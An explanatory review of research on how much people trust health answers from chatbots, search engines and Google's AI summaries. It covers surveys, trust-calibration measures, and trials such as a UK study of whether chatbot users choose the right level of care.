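# Trust in health answers from chatbots and search engines, and the value of a human second opinion

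## Where do people get health answers, and what would trusting them correctly mean?

People have typed symptoms into search engines since the 1990s. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also described them to chatbots, which are programs that answer questions in conversation. These chatbots run on large language models, software that learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Search engines and chatbots cost little or nothing and work at any hour, but both are sometimes wrong. Researchers study how much people trust health answers from each source, whether they trust the answers more when they are right, and what they do next. People may treat themselves at home, see a doctor, call an ambulance, or ask a clinician for a second opinion, meaning a separate judgement of the same problem.

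### What appears on the screen

Suppose someone has a painful, swollen calf. The cause could be a pulled muscle or a blood clot, and a clot needs treatment the same day. A search engine returns a ranked list of links, perhaps to a hospital's page on muscle strains, a government page on clots and a forum thread. Each link shows the publisher's name and a line or two of text. The ranking helps, but the person still has to choose a page, judge its source and work out whether it applies to their case.

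A chatbot returns a single answer based on the symptoms the person described, usually with some advice on when to seek care. The person can add a detail, such as a long flight the day before, and get a revised answer. Some chatbots attach links, but the person still reads only one account and may never see a page that disagrees with it.

Many search engines now show both formats on one page. Google often places an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. Its language model Gemini writes the summary and cites web pages. In 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recorded that summaries for health questions end with small print advising readers to consult a professional and warning that "AI responses may include mistakes."

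How often Google shows an AI summary depends heavily on how people phrase the question. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got summaries for 96.4% of them, averaging 283 words. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations for chatbots, and half had at least 31 words, far more than an ordinary search. An industry estimate in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) put the share at about 60% of health queries. Pew Research Center examined Google searches on all subjects in March 2025 and found that summaries appeared for only 8% of one- or two-word searches, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more. Someone who types "calf pain" may therefore still get mainly links, while someone who describes the problem in detail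 will probably see a summary first.

The AI summary blurs the comparison between search engines and chatbots, because a person who "used a search engine" may have read only text from a language model. Readers also can't treat the summary as a digest of the links beneath it. Agnoli and colleagues found that the summaries cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic health systems and government services. Two answers on the same results page can also disagree. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) used 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care to compare the AI summary with the featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from a web page and displays near the top. Where both appeared, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases.

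A study that compared a chatbot with a search page of plain links tested two different ways of finding health information. If the search page also showed an AI-written summary, the study may have compared one AI-written answer with another.

### How many people ask, and what they ask about

Health professionals are still the most common source of health answers. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 where they had sought information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year (KFF, 2026). Eighty percent named a health professional, 68% a search engine and 32% an AI tool or chatbot. KFF noted that many people who use search engines may be getting AI-written answers without looking for them, so the share who read such answers is probably higher than 32%. In the Annenberg survey of April 2025, 65% of those who looked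 up health questions online had noticed AI-written responses above their search results.

In May 2026, KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The share who never ask fell from 63% to 41%. Most of the growth in overall use came from people who consult a chatbot occasionally, whose share rose from 19% to 31%. Weekly use rose from 7% to 13%, while daily use hardly moved, from 6% to 7% (KFF, 2026).

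Those figures also depend heavily on how the question is worded. If 41% never use AI for health, then about six in ten do so at least occasionally, nearly twice the 32% that KFF found a few months earlier when it asked about the past year. Use is very unlikely to have doubled in that time. An answer option such as "occasionally" probably draws in people who tried it once or twice and would not otherwise count themselves as users. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) supports the lower figure. In this Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 34% said they used a chatbot for at least one of eight listed health reasons. About a third of US adults is therefore a fair summary of deliberate use in 2026.

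Why people use chatbots for health information matters more than how many people use them, because some uses leave more room for harm than others. In the Pew survey, 28% of adults used chatbots to get health information quickly and 22% to get it at little or no cost. A quarter used them to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. In those last two cases, the chatbot may be the only source a person consults before choosing a level of care. By contrast, a clinician has already looked at the problem when people use a chatbot to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%), and usually when they use one to make sense of lab results (20%). These are shares of all adults, only about half of whom use chatbots at all. Among those users, 50% use them to explain symptoms and 29% to decide about a visit, according to the question-by-question results from Pew Research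 Center (2026).

Few people start with a chatbot. In July 2026, YouGov asked 2,494 US adults where they had first turned for health information in the previous three months. Search engines led with 24%, followed by health professionals with 22%, while AI tools had 8%. YouGov also found search engines and health websites ahead in the United Kingdom. Still, a King's College London survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026 found that one in seven had used a chatbot instead of contacting a general practitioner or another National Health Service provider.

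### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The number of people who use chatbots and search engines for health answers does not show how much weight they give those answers. To study that, researchers distinguish trust, the attitude that a source will give reliable help, from reliance, the behaviour of using an answer to decide what to do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. A person can trust a chatbot in general and still ignore its answer to a particular question, or distrust chatbots and follow the advice anyway because the clinic is closed for the night.

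Verification means checking an answer against another source before acting on it. It gives people an alternative to immediately accepting or rejecting the answer.

Researchers measure trust mostly with ratings. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asked 5,111 US adults in October 2025 to rate the accuracy of each source they used. Of those who got health information from providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate, compared with 48% of those who used major health websites and 18% of those who used chatbots. In a second method, participants read an answer and say how likely they would be to follow it. In a third, they make a decision alone, see the AI's answer, then decide again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this design and calculates a switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person moves to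 the AI's answer. Having people commit first has a clear advantage, since somebody who already meant to see a doctor has not relied on a chatbot that recommends it. It is also somewhat artificial, because many people look up a symptom with no firm view to switch from.

Ratings are easy to collect but can mislead about behaviour, partly because results depend on the adjective used. Only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate in October 2025, yet 47% of chatbot health users called it extremely or very helpful in June 2026. The two surveys defined users a little differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. People can find an answer useful without being sure that it is right. Ratings in the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret. In the Annenberg survey, 63% found AI-written health information reliable, including 55% who chose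 "somewhat reliable". That rating doesn't show whether a person would skip an appointment on the strength of an answer.

People also overstate how often they check answers. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of those who had seen AI-written responses to health searches said they always or often followed links afterwards. Pew tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. The comparison is rough because Pew counted searches on every subject, most of them trivial, and people may well take more care with health questions. Still, the gap between what people report and what they do is large enough to justify preferring recorded behaviour wherever a study offers it.

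### What correct trust would look like

People can trust a system too much or too little. The idea of a right amount of trust came from research on industrial automation, where designers wanted operators to know when to rely on a machine and when to step in. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), that research treats trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Experimenters usually test this by making the tool better or worse and observing whether people rely on it more or less. The paper also points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. A headline about "trust" may therefore be based on a count of accepted answers.

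Trust in a health answer is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the answer is to be right. When trust is poorly calibrated, people may act on a wrong answer (overreliance) or reject a right one (underreliance). Experimenters can measure both only if they know which answers were right, so they usually work with prepared cases.

An invented example illustrates the measures. A chatbot gives 100 health answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Ruth accepts all of them. Omar accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Helen has decided to be sceptical but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so she rejects one in five at random and accepts, on average, 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

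| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Omar | 72 | 8 | 10% | 40% | 84 |
| Helen | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% | 68 |

Omar and Helen each accept 80 of the chatbot's 100 answers, which is also the number it gets right. A survey of how often they follow its advice would show no difference between them. But Omar is more likely to accept an answer if it is right, accepting 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, while Helen accepts 80% of each.

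The algebra is short. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers a person accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers the same person accepts. The overall acceptance rate is then

*a* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With *p* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.8, the equation holds for Omar (*h* = 0.9, *f* = 0.4), for Helen (*h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.8) and for a perfect judge who accepts every right answer and no wrong one (*h* = 1, *f* = 0). We therefore can't work out *h* and *f* from the average acceptance rate *a* alone. An average trust rating is even less informative, because four points out of five on a questionnaire does not correspond to any particular rate of acceptance.

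Ruth never questions the chatbot, yet she makes more correct decisions than Helen, because most of its answers are right and Helen rejects 16 good answers to avoid 4 bad ones. If every mistake does equal harm, blanket suspicion of a mostly accurate source makes people worse off. It helps only when acting on a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one. Omar's approach is easier to justify, because he does better than Ruth as long as accepting a wrong answer does more than two-thirds of the harm of rejecting a right one.

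In medicine, those harms depend on what the answer recommends. Rejecting sound advice to rest a strained calf may lead to an unnecessary appointment, while rejecting sound advice to go to hospital at once for a possible clot could be fatal. The table would count both as underreliance.

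## Do people trust a chatbot's health answer more than a search result?

Studies that directly compare trust in health answers from chatbots and search engines have had mixed results. People who use both rate them about equally trustworthy. A small laboratory experiment found more trust in ChatGPT than in Google, while a much larger one found that people trusted the same text less if they believed AI had written it. The studies asked different people to judge different things, which helps explain the mixed results.

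### People who use both rate them about the same

*Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,002 US adults in February 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 95.6% had used a search engine for health questions, and about a third had used a chatbot. The comparison between the two comes from a follow-up survey, in which 281 people who had used both rated each on seven-point scales.

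Among the 281 people who rated both tools, trust in chatbots and search engines did not differ significantly (p = 0.56, so a gap of the size observed would be unsurprising if people trusted both equally). The survey was probably large enough to detect all but a small average difference.

Participants rated search engines as more useful than chatbots. They also rated them as more relevant, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They saw chatbots as less biased and less beneficial to advertisers, and reported fewer negative feelings, such as distress, after reading chatbot answers. Most (57%) also found chatbots more human. Mendel and colleagues suggest that the trust ratings were equal because search engines seem more competent, while chatbots seem less likely to serve somebody else's interests. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure these two kinds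 of trust separately.

In the follow-up, 62% of the 281 respondents said they went first to a search engine with a health question, and 13.9% said a chatbot. All 281 already used chatbots for health, so the 13.9% doesn't apply to the original sample of 2,002. If the same share held for all the chatbot users in that sample, about 4% of the whole sample would have started with a chatbot. YouGov's figure for US adults in July 2026 was 8%. The samples and questions differ too much to measure growth precisely, but the survey describes an early stage of adoption. More than three-quarters of the 281 used ChatGPT and no other chatbot, at a time when many popular chatbots gave no references or inaccurate ones.

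Newer surveys have larger and more representative samples but don't ask people to compare chatbots and search engines directly. In the survey by Pasquini and colleagues, users were much less likely to give top ratings for accuracy to chatbots than to major health websites (18% and 48%), though 58% of chatbot users chose the middle answer, "somewhat accurate". Chatbots compared better on other qualities. Users found them about as easy to understand as the websites (41% and 42% gave the top ratings), more personalised (23% and 10%) and somewhat less convenient (48% and 59%).

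That comparison is with websites such as WebMD and Mayo Clinic. A search engine may also lead people to a forum or a shop selling supplements, so 48% is probably too high an estimate of trust in search results generally.

### When people try both tools

Surveys rely on people's memories of many different answers, whereas participants in *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) looked up health questions in a laboratory. The 21 participants, recruited through a university, each researched three questions with Google and three others with ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 without web access. Each set had one question about general facts, one about treatment and one about symptoms. Participants searched or chatted until they were satisfied, then rated the information on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

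Sun and colleagues studied 21 people, 15 of them aged 18 to 24. Average trust was 4.05 for information from ChatGPT and 3.77 for information from Google, a modest but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The type of question made no detectable difference, although with so few participants the study could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the extra trust in ChatGPT may reflect better answers or only more attractive presentation.

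The experiment also cannot show what people responded to, because the two tools differed in almost everything, including the wording, the layout, the company's name and the chance to ask a follow-up question. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the wording from that of the name attached to it. In an online survey of 142 people, some read health professionals' answers to health questions, while others read GPT-4's answers of similar length. The researchers labelled each answer as written by a professional or by AI, sometimes falsely, and every participant saw both labels.

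Participants trusted GPT-4's answers more than the professionals' answers, but they trusted an answer less when it was labeled as coming from AI, whether GPT-4 or a professional had written it. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings. The researchers had checked GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and excluded unsuitable ones, so the result doesn't show that people would also trust a chatbot more when it is wrong.

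Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of the label alone on a much larger scale. They showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews, labeling the same text either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they believed AI had produced it. Only one of the nine searches, on how often adults need vaccines, was a practical health question. Most of the others concerned policy, including gun control and taxes, so the direction of the effect is more informative for health questions than its size.

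These experiments suggest that people like the way language models write but trust an answer less when they know it came from AI. Li and Aral kept the wording the same, so they measured only this loss of trust. Participants in the 2024 experiment knew they were using ChatGPT and still trusted its information more, so for that young group the answers and the conversation apparently outweighed any loss of trust.

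### How people judge Google, ChatGPT and Alexa

Ratings reveal little about how people reach their verdicts. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025) used a think-aloud method, in which people describe what they are doing and thinking as they search. In the summer and autumn of 2024, 27 people aged 19 to 80 searched with Google, then ChatGPT (mostly version 3.5), then Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Each person researched whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, as well as a question from their own life, such as whether to take statins or how to treat a jellyfish sting.

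Google had just introduced its AI Overview summaries. About a third of participants commented on them, mostly with suspicion, and five said they skipped them. One remembered a notorious summary that had advised people to eat rocks. Nobody reported ending a search at the summary. Several complained that the summaries lacked sources, but Google's summaries do cite web pages, so these participants may not have noticed the links.

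Participants were more positive about ChatGPT, even when they doubted it. Twenty-three of the 27 praised its format or efficiency, while two-thirds worried that it cited no sources. One participant was "still skeptical 100%" but found the summary useful for deciding what to look up next. More than half used AI answers this way, to find search terms or narrow a question before turning to other sources. For these people, a low trust rating would have poorly predicted whether they used the tool.

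Alexa usually named its sources, but 11 participants thought them poor, and 17 said they wouldn't normally use it for such questions. Some also suspected Amazon of steering them towards its products. The spoken format may also lower trust. *Trust by Interface*, a small study by some of the researchers who compared ChatGPT with Google, used one language model to present health information as text, as speech and through an animated character, and found that people trusted the text most.

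Two features of the think-aloud study probably affected what people said. A researcher sat beside them and asked whether they trusted each result, which would make most people more careful than they are at home. Everyone also used Google before ChatGPT, so they had already read about the same question when they saw ChatGPT's answer. About half of participants said that familiar information was easier to trust, and some of ChatGPT's credibility may have come from the Google results.

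### The cues each format gives

People can rarely check a medical claim from their own knowledge, so they judge it partly by what appears around it. On a search page, the publishers' names let someone with a swollen calf tell a hospital's advice from that of a company selling compression socks. Most of the participants Sun and colleagues interviewed after the 2024 experiment said they trusted official websites. Many also distrusted Google for showing so much commercial material, so seeing who published a result can lower trust as well as raise it.

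A result's ranking is a less reliable cue. People tend to treat a higher position as a sign of credibility, although search engines also favour pages that are already popular. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that readers give disproportionate attention to the top results and that prominent viewpoints can shift their opinions, often without their noticing. The effect is strongest in people who had no firm opinion beforehand, which includes most people looking up an unfamiliar symptom. A wrong page near the top can therefore mislead them even if better pages appear below it.

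A chatbot's answer has no ranking and often no publisher, so readers have to judge it by the writing. In the interviews, participants said that a clear structure made ChatGPT's answers seem more reliable. They reacted differently to tone. One person trusted an answer less if it contained words such as "maybe", while another distrusted answers that sounded too certain. Participants also liked being able to describe a problem in a full paragraph and get a reply that addressed the details. Those details can make an answer more relevant, but a chatbot can repeat them and still reach the wrong conclusion.

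A single answer can also hide disagreement. Wardle and colleagues chose St John's wort because the evidence on it is unsettled and different tools were likely to give conflicting accounts. A reader may notice on a search page that one site recommends the herb and another warns against it, but a chatbot's answer shows the conflict only if the chatbot mentions it. Eleven of the 27 participants criticised Alexa and the AI Overviews for answers that were too brief or too confident and left out caveats or opposing views.

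Pasquini and colleagues found that 76% of US adults come across conflicting health information at least sometimes, and 54% find it at least somewhat difficult to know which version to trust. Many people would welcome a single answer, which removes that difficulty by hiding the conflicting versions.

Adding links to an AI-written answer restores some of the information a search page provides, but people can misread the links. Li and Aral randomly added references to some of the AI answers in their experiment. The references increased trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid, so most participants evidently treated the presence of a reference as evidence in itself. Colouring the text to show the AI's level of confidence reduced trust, even when some of the colouring indicated high confidence.

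Misleading cues are a problem in both search results and chatbot answers. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave 22 people a screen with ordinary search results on one side and a GPT-3.5 chatbot without source links on the other. One task asked whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps low back pain. A Cochrane review, a systematic summary of clinical studies, had concluded that it does not. Before searching, 13 of the 22 answered correctly, mostly by guessing. Afterwards only 3 did, yet average confidence had risen from 2.1 to 5.5 out of 7. Most had used both tools for this question. Mayerhofer and colleagues found that people misplaced their trust in both tools, but particularly in the chatbot, because it was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect.

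### Trust in AI summaries

AI summaries give one fluent answer, like a chatbot, but they do so on a search page that people associate with Google, beside links to familiar publishers. Appearing at the top may also make them seem more authoritative, because readers have learned to expect the best result there. As Agnoli and colleagues point out, Google has refined its ranking over three decades, and it is unclear whether the summaries meet the same standards for health information.

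Most people surveyed have some trust in AI-written information, but few trust it strongly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's April 2025 survey, 63% of health searchers called AI-written health information reliable, but only 8% chose "very reliable", and 25% considered it unreliable. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports less favourable results from August 2025. Among adults who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, including 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or none.

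Strong trust was rare in both surveys. Annenberg found fewer sceptics than Pew, but this doesn't mean that people trust summaries more on health than on other subjects. Annenberg asked health searchers about health information, while Pew asked about summaries on any subject. The response options may also have mattered. About 12% of Annenberg's respondents gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable answer, compared with about 1% of Pew's, so some people who would have told Pew they had little trust may have told Annenberg they weren't sure.

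General attitudes like these seem to affect how people respond to a particular summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with summaries that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries changed opinions and intended behaviour more among participants who already trusted AI. Placing the summary at the top or in the middle of the page did not reliably change that pattern.

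### Why surveys and experiments give different answers

The main comparisons differ in who took part and in what they rated.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel and colleagues, 2025 | 281 US adults who used both tools | Chatbots and search engines | Each tool in general | No significant difference in trust |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 21 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 | ChatGPT (GPT-4) and Google | Information they had just found | More trust in ChatGPT |
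| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 142 people in an online survey | Answers by GPT-4 and by professionals, with true or false labels | Answers they had just read | More trust in GPT-4's text, less under an AI label |
| Li and Aral, 2025 | 4,927 US adults | The same text presented as AI or as ordinary search | Text they had just read | Less trust when presented as AI |
| Pasquini and colleagues, 2026 | US adults who used each source, from a survey of 5,111 | Chatbots and major health websites | Accuracy of each source in general | 18% and 48% called them highly accurate |

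Sampling probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys. People who try a chatbot, dislike its answers and give up don't appear in a sample of current users. Enthusiasm for AI also affects who starts using chatbots. In the June 2026 survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned.

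The average for chatbot users hides a similar divide. Pasquini and colleagues found that 45% of those who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. The 45% is close to the 48% of health website users who said the same about information from those sites. A survey of frequent chatbot users could therefore find roughly equal trust in the two sources, while one that includes everyone who has tried a chatbot finds much lower trust in chatbots. The figures don't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots more often or frequent use builds trust.

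Trust ratings also depend on whether participants see a source. People rating "search engines" from memory may think of a hospital's website, a page full of advertisements or an AI summary, whereas people rating a particular answer respond to the names, links and labels in front of them. An experiment that hides the publisher's name on a web page removes one of people's main reasons for trusting it.

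Trusting a tool is also different from trusting its answer. People judge chatbots in general from news stories, other people's opinions and memories of past mistakes, but their trust in a single answer depends more on how convincing it looks. In the 2024 experiment, participants who trusted the information they found through Google also tended to trust Google itself (a correlation of 0.61). For ChatGPT the correlation was only 0.28 and not statistically significant, although 21 people are too few to establish that the two tools differ. Participants trusted ChatGPT's information more than Google's, but their intention to use each tool for health questions in future was about the same, averaging 3.52 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 3.57 for Google.

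## Do people reach better health decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine?

People usually look up a symptom to decide what to do about it, but trust ratings only measure how convincing they find the answer. Researchers test these decisions by giving people a medical problem with a known best answer, assigning them a source at random and scoring their choices. In a large UK trial of this kind, chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their ordinary sources, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Yet the same chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition when researchers gave them the whole case.

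### The UK trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lungs and bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined being the patient at home in one or two of the scenarios and answered two questions about each.

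For the first question, participants chose the healthcare service they needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The level of care a person chooses is called a disposition. The three doctors had revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best option.

The second question asked participants to name every medical condition they considered relevant to their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions worth considering, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions. Each scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

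Three groups each used a different chatbot. GPT-4o was the model the public was most likely to use at the time, Llama 3 was a freely downloadable model that companies could build medical products on, and Command R+ searched the internet before answering. A fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. The trial therefore compares chatbots with people's usual ways of looking up health information, most often search engines. Each group produced 600 answers.

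Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no participant involved, and asked them the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer contains one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
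| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate was therefore about 26 percentage points lower in conversations than for the models alone, and at least 34 points lower again in the final answers.

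The scoring may slightly overstate the models' performance. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so participants could safely list many possibilities, though they listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, which did better than the chatbot users. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, which is close to the upper limit, their odds were 0.5 and the control group's were 0.88, or about 47% of its answers. Control participants were also 1.57 times more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

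The control group named more relevant conditions, but no chatbot group differed significantly from it in how often people chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, only 43.0% of choices were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to choose less urgent care than the scenario required. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points between groups, but probably not a large one.

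Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner who led the medical side of the trial, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Most chatbot users in the trial chose the wrong level of care, which supports her warning. But most people in the control group did too, so the results give no reason to think that an ordinary search is safer for that decision.

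### Symptoms that people left out

To see why the models did worse with participants than on their own, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later.

These participants had just read a full description of the case, so they probably left details out because they didn't know which ones mattered. Somebody with a swollen calf might mention the pain and last weekend's football match but leave out a long flight, which a doctor would ask about. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors read the referral letter and questioned the patient before doing anything else. In 66 cases, the diagnosis they reached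 at that point agreed with the final one.

Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot can answer that question correctly without mentioning the more serious possibility.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot began with correct suggestions but added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, it gave a UK participant part of a US telephone number and advised calling the Australian emergency line.

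In a case that Bean and colleagues present as extreme, two participants had a scenario describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can be fatal without prompt treatment. They sent very similar descriptions of their symptoms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Neither could have noticed the contradiction, because each saw only one answer. The case doesn't show how often such contradictions occur.

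Search engines also depend on what people type, so leaving out symptoms cannot by itself explain why the control group named more relevant conditions. One possible reason is that health websites list a condition's typical symptoms, so readers can compare the list with their own case and may notice something they had ignored. The trial did not isolate this effect, and the control group may also have benefited from the quality of the National Health Service's website.

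### Correct suggestions that people did not use

More of the loss in accuracy came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

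The chatbot presented correct and incorrect suggestions in the same fluent prose, and participants had no medical training to help them choose. When asked to explain their decisions, two participants seemed to treat the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was more careful, and apparently held back a piece of information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Some participants also steered the conversation away from a mistake despite their lack of medical training.

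A medically sound reply can also leave people unsure what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when and where to seek care, gives the example of a reply to someone who is dizzy. The chatbot needed to ask one particular question next, but it put that question at the end, after other relevant medical information. Someone who is dizzy may well stop reading before reaching it.

Later accounts of the UK trial, such as *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tend to attribute the fall in accuracy largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. The trial's figures suggest this explains less than half of the fall. Even when the chatbot had enough information to mention a relevant condition, people left that condition out of their final answer at least half the time.

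### Finding services and choosing care

People do better with a chatbot when they know exactly what they want to find. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use either Google or Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. Between November 2024 and January 2025, participants completed eight tasks that involved finding health services and financial support. In one scenario, a man who used a wheelchair and struggled with English needed to know whether he qualified for a travel allowance and whom to call.

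Overall accuracy was almost the same, 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks. Of those who answered, 84% of Copilot users and 58% of Google users named the correct government service for aged care. Copilot users also listed more of the six criteria for the travel allowance, an average of 4.67 compared with 3.43. Differences on the other six tasks could have been due to chance, including two where Google users did better. They more often gave a correct helpline number (79% compared with 64%) and the full name and address of a nearby mental health centre (69% compared with 53%).

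A chatbot may be more useful for summarising rules than for finding a current telephone number, but a study of 97 people is too small to establish this. The scoring may also have favoured Copilot, because Simmich and colleagues did not deduct points for wrong information, and people who copy out more text have more chances to include the right criterion. Copilot users gave much longer answers, with a median of 158 characters compared with 65.

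The tasks avoided much of the difficulty of the UK trial because each one specified what to look for, so people did not have to decide which symptoms mattered or choose between possible diagnoses. On these tasks, the chatbot users did about as well as the search users. They were still more willing to adopt Google. The study used a free version of Copilot, and the researchers found subscription tools substantially more accurate when they tried them in September 2024.

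In 2021, Levine and Mehrotra had people without medical training judge written cases before and after searching the web. Searching slightly improved their diagnoses but not their choice of care.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to ChatGPT and Ada, an app built to assess symptoms. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care, then saw advice from one of the two tools and chose again.

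Advice from Ada raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. Advice from ChatGPT made no difference, with 54.8% correct before and 54.2% after. The researchers, not the participants, had entered the patient's full description into both tools, so omitted symptoms cannot explain why ChatGPT's advice did not help.

In an earlier test, Ada gave the right advice for 19 of the same 27 cases, or about 70%. People who improved from 53.2% to 64.5% therefore made about two-thirds of the gain possible from always following its advice. People without medical training can evidently benefit from written advice. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT's advice was less accurate or only harder to use. In a separate set of 24 interviews, some people said too much information overwhelmed them, and others criticised replies for being generic.

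Evidence from actual patients also suggests that specialised symptom tools help people choose appropriate care. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on what care people intended to seek and what they did after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. The assessment reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. This is encouraging for products designed to help people choose care, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot would have the same effect.

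### How much newer models know

One objection to these trials is that their models are out of date. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were already old when Bean and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then.

One way to measure the improvement since GPT-4o is to compare it with newer models on the same test. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model played the doctor, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and recording a diagnosis. GPT-4o diagnosed 66.4% of the cases correctly and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached 90.7%, which means they got about one in ten diagnoses wrong, compared with about one in three for GPT-4o.

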